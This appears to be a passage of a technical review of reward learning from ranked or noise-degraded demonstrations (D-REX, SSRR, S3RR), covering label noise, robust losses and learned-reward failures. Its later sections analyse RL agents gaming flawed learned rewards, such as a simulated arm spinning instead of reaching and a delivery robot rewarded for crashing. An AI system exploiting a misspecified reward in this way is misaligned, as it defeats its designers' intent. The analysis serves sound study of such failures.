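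In their last test, they ranked the robot demonstrations without a judge, by when the PPO agent had produced them during its training, assuming that later runs are better. Time is an imperfect proxy for quality, like the noise level in D-REX. Policies trained with this ranking still travelled further than the best demonstration in seven of eight settings, the same number as with the true ranking. In HalfCheetah, policies did about as well with either ranking. In Hopper, the policy trained on the largest set of demonstrations travelled 11.2 with the time ranking and 15.8 with the true one.

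### Why errors from luck average out

Suppose each label flips with probability *p*, independently of what the two runs contain. Let σ(Δ) be the Bradley-Terry probability that an unflipped label favours run B over run A, where Δ is now the difference in true return. After flipping, the label favours B with probability

$$(1-p)\,\sigma(\Delta) + p\,\big(1-\sigma(\Delta)\big) = p + (1-2p)\,\sigma(\Delta).$$

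If *p* is below one half, this probability is above one half exactly when σ(Δ) is, so the better run still ranks higher in most labels. For example, with σ(Δ) = 0.9 and *p* = 0.2, the better run ranks higher in 74 percent of the labels instead of 90 percent.

Ranking errors still weaken the evidence. An error rate of *p* multiplies the margin over one half by 1 − 2*p*, so the number of independent comparisons needed to detect that margin grows roughly as 1/(1 − 2*p*)². An error rate of 15 percent about doubles the data required, 36 percent requires about 13 times as much, and 45 percent requires about 100 times as much.

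Flipped labels also shrink differences in the learned reward. Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz (2025), in *Similarity as Reward Alignment*, point out that a wrong label pushes a Bradley-Terry reward in the wrong direction, and that this push grows, relative to a correct label's, with the gap between the two runs. When the model gives the correct ranking a probability of 0.82, a correct label pushes with strength 0.18 and a wrong one with strength 0.82, so the two balance when 18 percent of the labels are wrong. More generally, if a fraction *p* of the labels is wrong, the fitted gap in learned return can't exceed log((1 − *p*)/*p*), however large the true gap is.

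*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) tests the effect of noisy labels in a large dataset. The researchers drew 300,000 synthetic labels from a Bradley-Terry model, so 33.6 percent of them differed from the noiseless labels. The results followed the same scaling trend as with clean labels, with a slightly looser fit. The researchers suspect that more samples are needed for the noise to average out fully.

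D-REX can produce plenty of labels, but their errors aren't independent. One lucky rollout at ε = 0.75 creates a wrong label each time it is paired with a worse one at ε = 0.5. Recording new rollouts dilutes this error, while cutting more snippets from the existing rollouts repeats it.

HalfCheetah suggests that D-REX can work even when many labels are wrong. The average returns of the clone and a random policy differed by only about 100 points there. If returns at every noise level varied as much as the clone's did, about a third of the labels would be wrong even in comparisons between the clone and the random policy. Yet D-REX's most convincing improvement over a demonstrator was on HalfCheetah. Apparently, forward speed went with low noise often enough for the network to learn the association despite the exceptions.

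### Errors that depend on the behaviour

More data doesn't help when the chance of an error depends on what happens in the rollouts. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models this by making the probability of a flipped preference depend on the two rollouts' features instead of keeping it constant. Its examples are a judge who confuses similar-looking rollouts and one who misses a hard-to-see detail.

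Suppose a clone sometimes gets stuck, and a quarter of all pairs include a stuck run. The labels are wrong in 65 percent of those pairs and 5 percent of the others. The overall error rate is only 20 percent, which would be tolerable if the flips were random. But in pairs with a stuck run, a true preference of 0.9 turns into

$$0.65 + (1 - 1.3)\times 0.9 = 0.38,$$

so most labels favour the worse run. Additional rollouts would only make the network more certain that getting stuck is good. The stalled Breakout clones threatened D-REX in the same way.

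Some biases are less harmful. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) simulated judges whose errors clustered around a feature unrelated to the true preference. When the features followed a normal distribution, the learned preference still pointed in the right direction, and the methods behaved as they did with random flips. Errors are dangerous when they correlate with something the reward can learn and the agent can exploit.

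Human labels can match a task's reward less often than random guesses would. In *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) compared human preferences with the true reward in two Adroit datasets, in which a simulated robot hand manipulates a pen. The labels contradicted the reward in 60 percent of the pairs in one dataset and 55 percent in the other. Rajaram and colleagues report that the preference datasets they used, including Adroit's, contain 100 to 500 pairs each. With only 100 pairs, random labels could easily produce 55 percent disagreement, but 60 percent would hint at a systematic cause. The judges may have been looking for something other than what the reward measures.

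Yang and colleagues then flipped labels at random in four tasks with Quadruped, a simulated four-legged robot. Their method's performance declined gradually up to an error rate of 20 percent, but it still outperformed the alternatives. As the rate approached 50 percent, all the preference-based methods they tested got worse and their method's advantage shrank. They conclude that poor labels are the main limitation of their method on Adroit.

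The Quadruped test supports the point that a learner gains little from random labels, but it doesn't explain the Adroit scores. Their method scored 70 and 89 on the two pen datasets, although a learner that trusted labels with 60 percent errors should tend towards the wrong behaviour. Those scores may come mostly from the recorded behaviour. Both studies trained offline, on fixed recordings, and Rajaram and colleagues found that returns on Adroit varied a lot and hardly differed between methods.

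### Methods that tolerate wrong labels

Rajaram and colleagues' method, SARA, replaces pairwise comparisons with two sets, one of preferred runs and one of rejected runs, and learns a representation that separates them. The reward for a new run is its similarity to the preferred set as a whole, so a few mislabelled runs have little influence. They tested SARA on human preference datasets, flipping an additional 0, 10, 20 or 40 percent of the labels. The table compares it with Preference Transformer, a Bradley-Terry reward model, on one of the tasks, a two-legged walker with many expert runs in its data. Correlation in the table is between the learned and true rewards at each step.

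| Labels flipped | Bradley-Terry correlation | Bradley-Terry return | SARA correlation | SARA return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50 | 110 | 0.84 | 108 |
| 10% | 0.33 | 110 | 0.86 | 109 |
| 20% | 0.11 | 109 | 0.81 | 108 |
| 40% | −0.14 | 94 | 0.51 | 109 |

At a 20 percent error rate, the Bradley-Terry reward had lost most of its connection to the true reward, but the policy trained on it did as well as before. Offline training keeps a policy close to the recorded behaviour, which is enough for a high score when the recordings come from experts. D-REX lacks this protection because its agent explores freely and can follow a faulty reward into any behaviour. A good return in an offline benchmark is therefore weak evidence that D-REX could tolerate the same error rate.

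Across six tasks and four flip rates, SARA did better than Preference Transformer in 16 of 24 comparisons, by 5.5 points on average. However, it would be an awkward replacement for the ranking loss in D-REX, because a rollout at ε = 0.5 is preferred in some pairs and rejected in others. The rollout would belong in both the preferred and rejected sets, and the gradations between noise levels would largely disappear. Rewarding similarity to the preferred runs may also discourage the agent from outperforming them.

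Other methods keep the pairwise comparisons and change the loss. If the flip probability is known, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a correction used in training language models:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{(1-p)\,\mathcal{L}(\text{label as given}) - p\,\mathcal{L}(\text{label reversed})}{1-2p}.$$

This equals the loss on clean labels when averaged over random flips. The denominator reaches zero at *p* = 0.5, where the labels contain no information. According to the guide, values of *p* from 0.05 to 0.2 cover most real annotation noise. The Adroit figures are well above this range.

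*On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) studies losses that don't require knowing *p*, the probability that a label is flipped. A loss is symmetric if its values for a label and the reversed label always add up to a constant *C*. Random flips turn the expected loss ℒ into (1 − 2*p*)ℒ + *pC*, which has the same minimizer as ℒ for any *p* below one half. The usual pairwise ranking loss isn't symmetric, because its penalty for a confident mistake has no upper limit.

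These corrections work best when every pair is equally likely to be flipped. In D-REX, the chance of a flip depends on how far apart the two noise levels are, and a user can't measure that chance without true returns. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) likewise considers it more realistic to flip close comparisons more often than clear ones.

The same error rate can also do much more damage in one task than in another. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) learns a cost for unsafe behaviour from preferences and measures how far the distribution of learned costs is from the true one. When 30 percent label noise was added, this distance rose from 16.8 to 82.8 in a robot navigation task, but only from 5.9 to 9.4 in a driving task. In navigation, the method was much more accurate than a Bradley-Terry baseline with clean labels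 (16.8 against 42.7), but slightly less accurate at 30 percent noise (82.8 against 79.6).

*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* tries to identify the wrong labels. In simulations, it detected nearly all flips of clear-cut preferences, but the researchers conclude that no method can undo flips on close calls. A reversed close call looks much like a correct one, so it can't be detected from the data. In D-REX, luck mostly causes errors on close pairs, so dropping those pairs before training is reasonable, even though many of their labels are correct.

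## Does it matter how much worse each noise level is?

D-REX's labels record which of two rollouts had less noise, but not how much less. Chen and colleagues developed SSRR because they objected that this discards useful information. Their objection is correct for the ranking loss alone, but weaker for a network trained with that loss. SSRR adds the sizes of the differences, but relies on its own assumption to do so.

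### Where the middle return settles

Take three rollouts with increasing noise levels and learned returns r₁, r₂ and r₃. Chen and colleagues prove that training on D-REX's loss puts the middle return exactly halfway between the other two:

$$r_2 = \frac{r_1 + r_3}{2}.$$

The proof holds r₁ and r₃ fixed and looks for the r₂ that minimises the loss. Only two of the three comparisons involve r₂. Apart from a constant factor, and with σ for the sigmoid function, they contribute

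$$-\log \sigma(r_1 - r_2) - \log \sigma(r_2 - r_3).$$

The comparison with the cleaner rollout pushes r₂ down, and the comparison with the noisier one pushes it up. They balance when the derivative is zero, which requires σ(r₂ − r₁) = σ(r₃ − r₂). Since σ is strictly increasing, r₂ − r₁ = r₃ − r₂, so r₂ is the midpoint of r₁ and r₃.

The noise levels don't appear in this result. The middle return falls at the midpoint whether the rollouts have 0, 50 and 100 percent noise or 0, 1 and 100 percent noise. But a runner with one random action in a hundred should run almost as well as one with none.

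The proof holds only when r₁ and r₃ are fixed. If they can move too, the loss has no minimum, because it keeps falling as the gaps widen. That alone doesn't solve D-REX's problem, since three returns that start out equal spread apart evenly, and the middle one stays at the midpoint.

A more important limit is that the proof assumes each return can be set independently, whereas a reward network scores every rollout with the same function of the states. Suppose the learned reward is a multiple *w* of speed, and the runs at 0, 1 and 100 percent noise cover 100, 99 and 0 metres. Their learned returns are 100*w*, 99*w* and 0, so no positive *w* puts the middle return halfway between the other two. The network could only do that by finding another feature that separates the first two runs as clearly as the last two.

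Random variation between runs can also help training recover some information about distance, even though no single label contains any. If distances at each noise level have a standard deviation of 20 metres, the run with 1 percent noise covers more ground than the clean one in about 49 percent of pairs. Training then favours a small gap between those levels, because with a large gap, a reward based on speed would give confident but wrong predictions about half the time. A network that memorises individual rollouts would come closer to the midpoint.

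D-REX's robot experiments also used distance crudely, by dropping pairs whose noise levels differed by less than 0.3. With levels of 0, 0.01 and 1, this rule removes the comparison between the first two, so the labels give no reason to score them differently. With levels of 0, 0.5 and 1, it keeps all three comparisons.

### Fitting the reward to a curve

SSRR estimates how far performance falls at each noise level and trains the reward to reproduce those amounts. It starts with adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which learns a reward and a policy from the demonstrations together. Like GAIL, AIRL trains the policy against a classifier that estimates whether a state and action came from the demonstrator. The classifier has the form

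$$D(s,a) = \frac{e^{f(s,a)}}{e^{f(s,a)} + \pi(a \mid s)},$$

where D is the estimated probability that the pair came from the demonstrator. The function *f* becomes SSRR's first reward, and the policy replaces D-REX's clone.

The program runs this policy at 21 noise levels between 0 and 1 and adds up *f* over each rollout. This gives an estimated return for every rollout without using the true reward. The estimates are erratic, so SSRR smooths them with an S-shaped curve, a stretched and shifted sigmoid:

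$$g(\varepsilon) = \frac{c}{1+e^{-k(\varepsilon - x_0)}} + y_0.$$

The four parameters set the curve's height (*c*), its steepness and direction (*k*), the noise level at which it is steepest (x₀), and its vertical position (y₀).

For example, with *c* = 900, *k* = −10, x₀ = 0.4 and y₀ = 100, the curve gives 984 at ε = 0, 982 at ε = 0.01, 342 at ε = 0.5 and 102 at ε = 1. One percent noise lowers the value by 2 points, and 50 percent noise lowers it by 642. The midpoint rule would assign 543 to both of these noise levels.

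SSRR then trains a second reward network so that its total over a rollout matches the curve at that rollout's noise level:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\sum_{t} \hat{R}_\theta(s_t, a_t) - g(\varepsilon)\right)^2\right].$$

A snippet's target is proportional to its length. In the example, a 200-step snippet from a 1,000-step rollout at ε = 0.5 has a target of 68. Chen and colleagues used snippets of 50 to 500 steps. They trained the final agent on this second reward with soft actor-critic (SAC), another common reinforcement learning algorithm.

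One weakness of this plan is that AIRL trains its reward on the demonstrations and on the policy's own behaviour, so the reward may be unreliable for much noisier rollouts. Noisy-AIRL, the version that Chen and colleagues recommend, adds noise to the policy while AIRL is training. In the classifier's loss, it multiplies each of the noisy policy's actions by an importance weight,

$$\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_\varepsilon(a \mid s)},$$

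where π_ε is the noisy policy. Suppose the original policy takes some action 1 percent of the time. With four actions and ε = 0.2, the noisy policy takes it 5.8 percent of the time, so each occurrence gets a weight of about 0.17. This keeps random actions from dominating the training data. The weights don't correct for how often each state occurs, so the classifier still learns about the unusual states that noise leads to.

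In the simulated tasks, however, the noise during this training never exceeded 0.25, and about half of the rollouts had none. SSRR then uses the reward to grade rollouts with ε up to 1, so it still has to extrapolate across three-quarters of the range.

### How good is the evidence for the curve?

To justify the sigmoid, Chen and colleagues fitted it to the S-shaped declines they had measured in Atari games and simulated robot tasks. The sigmoid had an average R² (the share of the variation that a curve explains) of 0.996, compared with 0.812 for the relationship implied by D-REX, presumably a straight line for evenly spaced noise levels.

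The Atari curves are weak evidence that performance often falls in an S shape. They have only five noise levels, and a sigmoid with four adjustable parameters can pass close to almost any five points that fall steadily. A sigmoid can also approximate a straight line, so it should never fit much worse than one. The robot curves are better evidence because they have 20 noise levels.

All of these curves came from fully trained agents, while SSRR applies the sigmoid to a policy learned from poor demonstrations. A sigmoid can only rise or only fall, so it can't represent a stalled clone that improves with a little noise and then gets worse with more. The formula also doesn't force the curve to fall. If the first reward scores noisy rollouts higher, SSRR can fit a rising curve and train the agent to favor noisy behavior. D-REX's fixed labels rule out this error.

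### Better rewards or better rollouts?

Chen and colleagues tested SSRR and D-REX on three simulated robots, giving both methods the same noisy rollouts. They generated the rollouts with Noisy-AIRL, ordinary AIRL and behavioural cloning, and made five datasets with each. The table shows the average correlation between learned and true returns.

| Task | SSRR, Noisy-AIRL | D-REX, Noisy-AIRL | SSRR, AIRL | D-REX, AIRL | SSRR, cloning | D-REX, cloning |
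|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.941 | 0.860 | 0.917 | 0.895 | 0.883 | 0.845 |
| Hopper | 0.940 | 0.880 | 0.813 | 0.797 | −0.050 | −0.023 |
| Ant | 0.970 | 0.199 | 0.615 | 0.335 | 0.649 | 0.621 |

The unseen test rollouts came from a SAC agent saved every 1,000 training steps, so they ranged from poor to good performance. Chen and colleagues also turned off the rule that ends a Hopper or Ant run when the robot falls. With that rule on, a constant reward of +1 per step would have correlated almost perfectly with the true reward, because better runs last longer.

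On Hopper, the source of the rollouts mattered far more than the method. Changing from cloning to Noisy-AIRL raised D-REX's correlation from about zero to 0.880, and using SSRR instead of D-REX on the Noisy-AIRL rollouts added only 0.06. All the differences on HalfCheetah were small. Ant is the strongest case for SSRR, which reached 0.970 on the same Noisy-AIRL rollouts that gave D-REX 0.199. But accounting for how much worse each noise level is may not fully explain that gap, because SSRR also used the reward that Noisy-AIRL had learned, which D-REX did not use, and its reward network took actions as well as states as input.

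The paper's figures for D-REX on Hopper are inconsistent. The introduction gives a correlation of 0.797, but the table lists that figure under ordinary AIRL and gives −0.023 for D-REX with cloning, the method's original form. The abstract's average of about 0.75 for earlier work also depends on the 0.797 figure, since the three cloning figures average only 0.48. The mistake makes the original D-REX look better than it was in these tests.

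SSRR also put more pairs of rollouts in the right order: 87.5 percent against 79.4 on HalfCheetah, 85.4 against 80.2 on Hopper, and 88.0 against 68.1 on Ant. So its advantage isn't only in estimating how much worse one rollout is than another, since that alone wouldn't have improved the ordering.

The policies trained on these rewards had the following average true returns.

| Task | Demonstrations | Demonstrator, average | Demonstrator, best | SSRR | D-REX |
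|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 1 | 1,085 | 1,085 | 2,853 | 1,619 |
| Hopper | 4 | 1,130 | 1,253 | 3,298 | 1,574 |
| Ant | 10 | 1,157 | 1,202 | 3,944 | 2,185 |

SSRR performed clearly best in all three tasks. D-REX also beat the best demonstration in each, which gives some independent support to its original claim. However, Chen and colleagues trained each policy on whichever of five learned rewards correlated best with the true reward, which a user couldn't do. This selection probably helped SSRR little, because with Noisy-AIRL its five correlations hardly varied within a task.

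They also tried SSRR on a real robot arm playing table tennis. They guided the arm by hand through five weak topspin strikes, then added random disturbances to the speed of each joint at nine levels. They could not replace whole actions at random, as in the simulations, because they controlled the arm by speed. The final policy returned the ball 32 percent faster than the demonstrations. It succeeded on 75 percent of strikes, compared with 20 percent for the policy from ordinary AIRL.

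The paper also reports 40 percent more topspin. Its table shows that the ball's downward acceleration rose by only 14 percent, but that acceleration includes gravity, so the part due to spin may have grown by more. The comparison includes only successful SSRR strikes, ten in all, which makes the policy look more consistent than it was. Still, the trial shows that the approach can work outside a simulator and without replacing whole actions at random.

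### Can a reward from poor demonstrations grade them?

SSRR's targets are only as good as AIRL's first reward. If AIRL's training succeeds completely, the policy behaves exactly like the demonstrator and the classifier can do no better than guess. D is then one half everywhere, which requires

$$f(s,a) = \log \pi(a \mid s).$$

The reward for an action is then the logarithm of how often the demonstrator takes it. This measures how typical the action is, which can differ from how good it is. AIRL treats frequent actions as good because it assumes the demonstrator is close to optimal, but SSRR applies AIRL to demonstrators who are not close to optimal.

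Real training does not reach this ideal, and the method can still work if rollouts become less typical at about the same rate as they become worse. A running robot with more random actions usually looks less like the demonstrator and also runs more slowly. But if 10 percent noise makes the robot's movements jerky without slowing it down, the first reward may drop sharply, and SSRR will then train the second reward to penalise jerkiness by the size of that drop. D-REX could also learn to penalise jerkiness, but its labels don't determine the size of the penalty.

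The accuracy of the curve may not matter much for beating the demonstrator, though. Li, Pan and colleagues (2023) report in *Distance-rank Aware Sequential Reward Learning for Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Demonstrations* that a 2021 study of SSRR by Yuchen Cui and colleagues found that extrapolation came mainly from giving noisier behaviour a lower reward, whatever the exact form of the reward. That would mean D-REX already has the most important ingredient. Both methods also have to extrapolate above the noise-free policy, since none of SSRR's rollouts has a target higher than that policy's value.

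Li and colleagues add distances to D-REX differently. They keep the ranking loss and assume that the difference in return between two rollouts is proportional to the distance between the noisy policies that produced them. Their network learns an internal description of each rollout that places rollouts from similar policies close together. They report a correlation of 0.99 between learned and true rewards, but their network also processes each step in the context of the whole snippet, so the result doesn't show how much the distances contributed.

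Proportionality is a strong assumption. In the earlier example of a robot crossing a narrow beam, raising ε from 0 to 0.1 cuts the chance of success from 100 to 12 percent, while raising it from 0.1 to 1 cuts it only from 12 percent to 0. Most of the loss happens between 0 and 0.1, even though the policies at those two levels are much more alike than the policies at 0.1 and 1. A sigmoid could fit this decline if the first reward reflected it.

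### Degrading the training instead of the actions

In 2021, Chen and colleagues proposed S3RR (Systematic Self-Supervised Reward Regression), which keeps SSRR's curve but doesn't add noise to actions. They avoided random noise because how much it harms performance depends on when it occurs, and because random play isn't always the worst behaviour.

S3RR instead trains several AIRL policies under increasingly poor conditions and assigns each a degradation level between 0 and 1. One version reduces the number of demonstrations from ten to six, three and one. Another shrinks the networks from five layers to one, with four or eight units per layer. The third adds a penalty that pushes more of the policy network's weights towards zero. Each level requires its own AIRL training run, so the amount of computation grows with the number of levels.

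| Method | HalfCheetah correlation | HalfCheetah return | Ant correlation | Ant return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S3RR, fewer demonstrations | 0.936 | 573 | 0.941 | 956 |
| S3RR, smaller networks | 0.977 | 4,968 | 0.816 | 944 |
| S3RR, sparser weights | 0.996 | 8,022 | 0.741 | 952 |
| SSRR with Noisy-AIRL | 0.941 | 2,853 | 0.970 | 3,944 |

The HalfCheetah result for sparser weights is impressive, since the best demonstration scored only 1,246. On Ant, however, all three S3RR policies did worse than the average demonstration, which scored 1,298. The version with fewer demonstrations did worse even though its correlation on Ant was high, at 0.941, the same as SSRR's on HalfCheetah.

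Chen and colleagues took the SSRR figures from their 2020 paper, which used different demonstrations, so the comparison isn't controlled. They also describe the best S3RR policy as 415 percent better than SSRR, but 415 is the difference in percentage points between S3RR's return (644 percent of the best demonstration's) and SSRR's (229 percent). The S3RR policy's return was about 181 percent higher than SSRR's.

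The Ant experiments also show that a systematic method can put its levels in the wrong order. The AIRL policy did well with a weight penalty of 1 and also with a penalty of 100, which was supposed to produce the worst policy. With a penalty of 10 it acted at random. S3RR therefore still depends on performance falling with each increase in the penalty, which may be harder to predict than the effect of random actions.

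### Interpolating between the agent and an expert

Intermediate levels can also come from mixing good and bad behaviour. In *A Ranking Game for Imitation Learning*, Sikchi, Saran and colleagues (2022) start with a near-optimal expert and rank its behaviour above that of the agent in training. The reward network learns to score the agent's states near 0 and the expert's near a chosen value *k*. The agent then trains on this reward, and its new behaviour goes into the next comparison.

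To add levels in between, the program averages an agent rollout τ_A and an expert rollout τ_E step by step:

$$\tau_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,\tau_A + \alpha\,\tau_E, \qquad \text{target reward per step} = \alpha k.$$

If the agent moves at 2 metres per second at some step and the expert at 10, the mixture with α = 0.25 moves at 4 and has a target of 0.25*k*. These mixed rollouts are only training examples for the reward network, and no robot performs them. The ranking of the mixtures is guaranteed to match the true one if the true reward is linear in the features being averaged, but otherwise it can be wrong. For example, if the agent steers left around a tree and the expert steers right, the average of their paths runs into the tree, yet the program ranks it above the agent's safe route.

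Sikchi and colleagues also varied the spacing of the targets. Learning was faster when the gaps were larger near the agent's behaviour and smaller near the expert's, but making this difference too large slowed learning again. One version of their method also learned more slowly and less steadily without the mixtures. The size of each gap can therefore affect how easily an agent learns from a reward, even when the order stays the same.

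The two main versions reached 87 to 101 percent of the expert's performance on five simulated robots when given one expert rollout without its actions. But the method is designed to match a good expert, so these results don't show that mixing would help an agent surpass a poor demonstrator. Sikchi and colleagues also acknowledge the rewards they learned were not robust enough to reuse.

### Measuring the strength of a preference

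Recent research on human preferences suggests when it is worth measuring how much worse one option is than another. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) prove that no algorithm using only the order of answers to each question can always select the best language model from those available. For example, one model might correct a dangerous medical error, while another improves the wording of two harmless answers. The second model wins two of the three comparisons, though almost anyone would choose the first.

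The Bradley-Terry model estimates how strongly people prefer an option from how often they choose it, but this can also mislead. People nearly always prefer correct spelling to a spelling mistake and correct medical advice to incorrect advice, so the two improvements look equally important. Most preference datasets also contain only one judgement per pair, which isn't enough to estimate a frequency.

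Whitfill and Slocum therefore asked people how much they would pay for the better answer. They collected judgements on more than 25,000 pairs and trained a model to predict the amounts, using a squared error much like SSRR's. Labelling took roughly 6 to 10 percent longer than it did when people gave only the order. Unlike in SSRR, a person supplied each distance, so the targets didn't depend on a reward learned from imperfect behaviour.

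It may be enough to know which preferences are stronger, without knowing how much stronger. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) ranks comparisons from strongest to weakest, using signals such as how quickly a person answered or how many judges agreed. Its loss encourages a larger gap in learned value for a stronger preference, without fixing the size of the gap. D-REX could use the difference in noise levels as the signal, assuming only that a larger difference in noise usually means a larger difference in return. This assumption is weaker than a sigmoid or proportionality, but it would still fail in the beam example.

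With simulated response times, this method needed 61 to 83 percent as much data as an ordinary Bradley-Terry model to match its performance. Real response times did not help on a language dataset, but agreement between judges raised accuracy on a separate benchmark by 3 percentage points.

The test most similar to D-REX used three simulated robots and a driving task. Kaufmann and colleagues took both the preferences and their strengths from the true reward, so the strengths were as accurate as possible. Policies generally improved, but the gains were often too small to distinguish from chance with five runs. This makes it less likely that distances alone explain SSRR's large gains over D-REX. Distances could matter more when all the rollouts are degraded versions of one policy, because the order of such rollouts rules out fewer rewards.

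## How can the learned reward mislead, and how can that be caught?

Even when every comparison in the data is correct, a reward that agrees with all of them can still encourage behaviour that the task penalises. For example, a delivery robot's true reward might be its progress minus its collisions. If the cloned policy averages 10 units of progress and 6 collisions per run, and a random policy averages 1 unit and 2 collisions, their average true returns are 4 and −1, so D-REX correctly ranks the clone higher.

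Now train a reward with one weight for progress and one for collisions, both starting at zero. Each step of training on the pairwise ranking loss changes the weights by

$$\Delta w = \lambda\,(1-P)\left(\Phi_{\mathrm{BC}} - \Phi_{\mathrm{random}}\right) = \lambda\,(1-P)\,(9,\,4),$$

where λ is the step size and P is the predicted probability that the clone's run is better. The weights always move in the direction (9, 4), so a collision earns 4/9 as much as a unit of progress, when it should cost a full unit. The table scales the learned reward so that a unit of progress is worth 1, and adds two policies that the data don't contain.

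| Policy | Progress | Collisions | True return | Learned return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1 | 2 | −1 | 1.9 |
| Clone | 10 | 6 | 4 | 12.7 |
| Careful | 12 | 0 | 12 | 12.0 |
| Reckless | 10 | 30 | −20 | 23.3 |

The error doesn't show in the data, because the learned reward also ranks the clone above the random policy. But an agent trained on this reward can raise its return by crashing more often. Copying the demonstrator would have kept collisions at 6 per run, so training on the learned reward can make the robot worse than the clone.

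The true weights also fit the ranking. The comparison only requires that nine times the progress weight plus four times the collision weight be positive. Any collision weight above −2.25 times the progress weight meets this condition. Training produces a positive collision weight because it starts with the weights at zero and takes the most direct path to weights that fit.

Intermediate noise levels can correct this, but only if collisions rise before they fall as noise increases. Suppose a moderately noisy clone averages 7 units of progress and 7 collisions. Its true return is 0, so the ranking remains correct, and the noise-free clone differs from it by (3, −1). Early in training, the learned reward still favors collisions because the three pairwise differences add up to (18, 8). Once the network orders the wider-gap pairs confidently, the (3, −1) pair dominates training and the collision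 weight eventually turns negative. If the moderately noisy clone instead averages 5 units of progress and 4 collisions, both entries in every difference are positive, and further training does not correct the collision weight.

### Habits that look like goals

Comparing a clone of the demonstrator with noisier copies of itself shows how the demonstrator's behaviour differs from random behaviour. In the D-REX paper, Brown and colleagues reason that features are likely to be good if they are more common in noise-free runs, and bad if they are more common in noisy ones. This works for mistakes that resemble noise. If a driver sometimes brakes for no reason, adding random actions makes needless braking more common, so the learned reward penalises it.

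D-REX can correct a demonstrator's slips but may amplify habits such as tailgating. A random driver almost never stays two metres behind another car, because doing so takes skill. Tailgating therefore becomes rarer as noise rises, and the learned reward may treat it as part of the goal. This risk is probably greater with human demonstrators, who often repeat the same mistake.

*Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman and colleagues, 2020) reports a small experiment that is consistent with this argument. They generated 100 random 6 by 6 grid worlds with four features and measured how far a policy trained on the learned reward fell short of the best possible return. The average shortfall was 0.006 with 20 random runs ranked by true return, and 0.034 with 20 optimal demonstrations, each ranked above random runs. Using 30 demonstrations didn't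 reduce it. Because the demonstrations were optimal, nearly all of those automatic labels should have been correct. The experiment had only one level of noise, so D-REX might do better, but it shows that correct labels can leave an error that more data of the same kind doesn't remove.

### Traces of the noise

A reward network can also predict the labels from side effects of noise that have little to do with the task. D-REX assigns labels by noise level, so the best predictor of a label is the amount of noise. A network that could detect random actions would count about 12 in a 50-step snippet at ε = 0.25 and 25 at ε = 0.5, and would correctly order more than 99 percent of pairs of snippets from the two levels. Ranking by true return can be much less accurate. If the return falls by 25 points between those levels and varies by 20 points from run to run, it correctly orders only about 81 percent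 of pairs of whole rollouts.

On a robot, the most likely trace of the injected noise is jerky motion. A network that learned to reward smoothness could rank the rollouts accurately, yet an agent trained on its output might stand still. This failure is plausible but undocumented. On HalfCheetah, D-REX scored five times as much as the demonstrator, which a robot standing still could not have done. This suggests that smoothness did not dominate the reward there. Randomness is even easier for the network to detect when the reward takes actions as input, as SSRR's does.

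A learned reward can assign a run a high return because it is long rather than because it was played well. This contributed to D-REX's start-screen failure, and Brown and colleagues found it again when they tested rewards on human play in Space Invaders. One of the researchers played in eight styles, some of them deliberately bad. In one run, the player hid behind a barrier without shooting and scored 0, but the run lasted 938 steps and its predicted return was 83. In another, the player shot only some columns of aliens and scored 315 in 728 steps, but the predicted return was only 56. When the researchers cut every run to 600 steps, the three highest-scoring runs also had the three highest predicted returns.

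That reward was learned from runs ranked by game score, so noise labels did not cause the problem. But noise labels could easily cause the same problem, because random actions shorten a run in any game where mistakes are fatal. Training on snippets of equal length doesn't prevent this, as the start-screen failure showed.

The evidence on other shortcuts is weaker. In the D-REX paper, Brown and colleagues covered small patches of the screen and recorded how much the predicted reward changed. In Pong, the network responded to the ball and paddles but also to artefacts outside the playing field. In Enduro, the frame with the highest reward showed the lighting change as the car entered a new section of the track. Lighting could stand in for progress, as the odometer could for T-REX. These tests show which pixels affect the predicted reward, but not whether an agent could exploit them.

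### Accurate rewards that produce bad behaviour

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) tested how often such errors ruin the final policy. Causal confusion means that a model relies on features that accompany the right answer in its training data without causing it. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls this reward confusion when it happens during reward learning, and compares it to the behavior of an agent in the game CoinRun that learns to run to the right instead of fetching the coin, because the coin was always on the right during training.

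Tien and colleagues generated their data much as D-REX does. For each task, they trained an expert on the true reward and ran it at six noise levels from 0 to 1. The largest dataset contained all 52,326 pairs from 324 rollouts. Unlike D-REX, they labelled each pair by the rollouts' true returns, so wrong labels could not have caused the failures. They then tested each learned reward on 1,770 pairs from 60 other rollouts.

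In Reacher, a two-jointed arm has to move its tip to a target. In Feeding, a robot arm brings a spoonful of food to a person's mouth, and in Itch Scratching it scratches a spot on a person's arm. The table compares agents trained on the learned reward with agents trained on the true reward. Results are averaged over three training runs.

| Task | Held-out accuracy | Success, learned reward | Success, true reward | Learned return, learned reward | Learned return, true reward |
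|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10% | 83% | 45.0 | 3.4 |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% | 277.2 | 124.0 |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% | 16.6 | 10.3 |

The last two columns show that in every task, the policy that failed more often had the higher learned return, so the training algorithm had maximized the learned reward, but that reward was wrong.

In Reacher, the arm folded up and spun very fast. High joint speeds were correlated with slightly higher true rewards in the training data, so the network gave speed a small positive weight. Spinning produced speeds well above those in the data, so even with a small weight, speed added more to the learned reward than reaching the target did. When the arm wasn't spinning, the network correctly scored a folded arm below a successful reach.

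In Feeding, most rollouts approached the mouth from the front. The network learned to reward a smaller signed distance between spoon and mouth, which keeps falling as the spoon moves past the mouth and behind the head. The correct reward depends on the absolute distance, which rises once the spoon passes the mouth.

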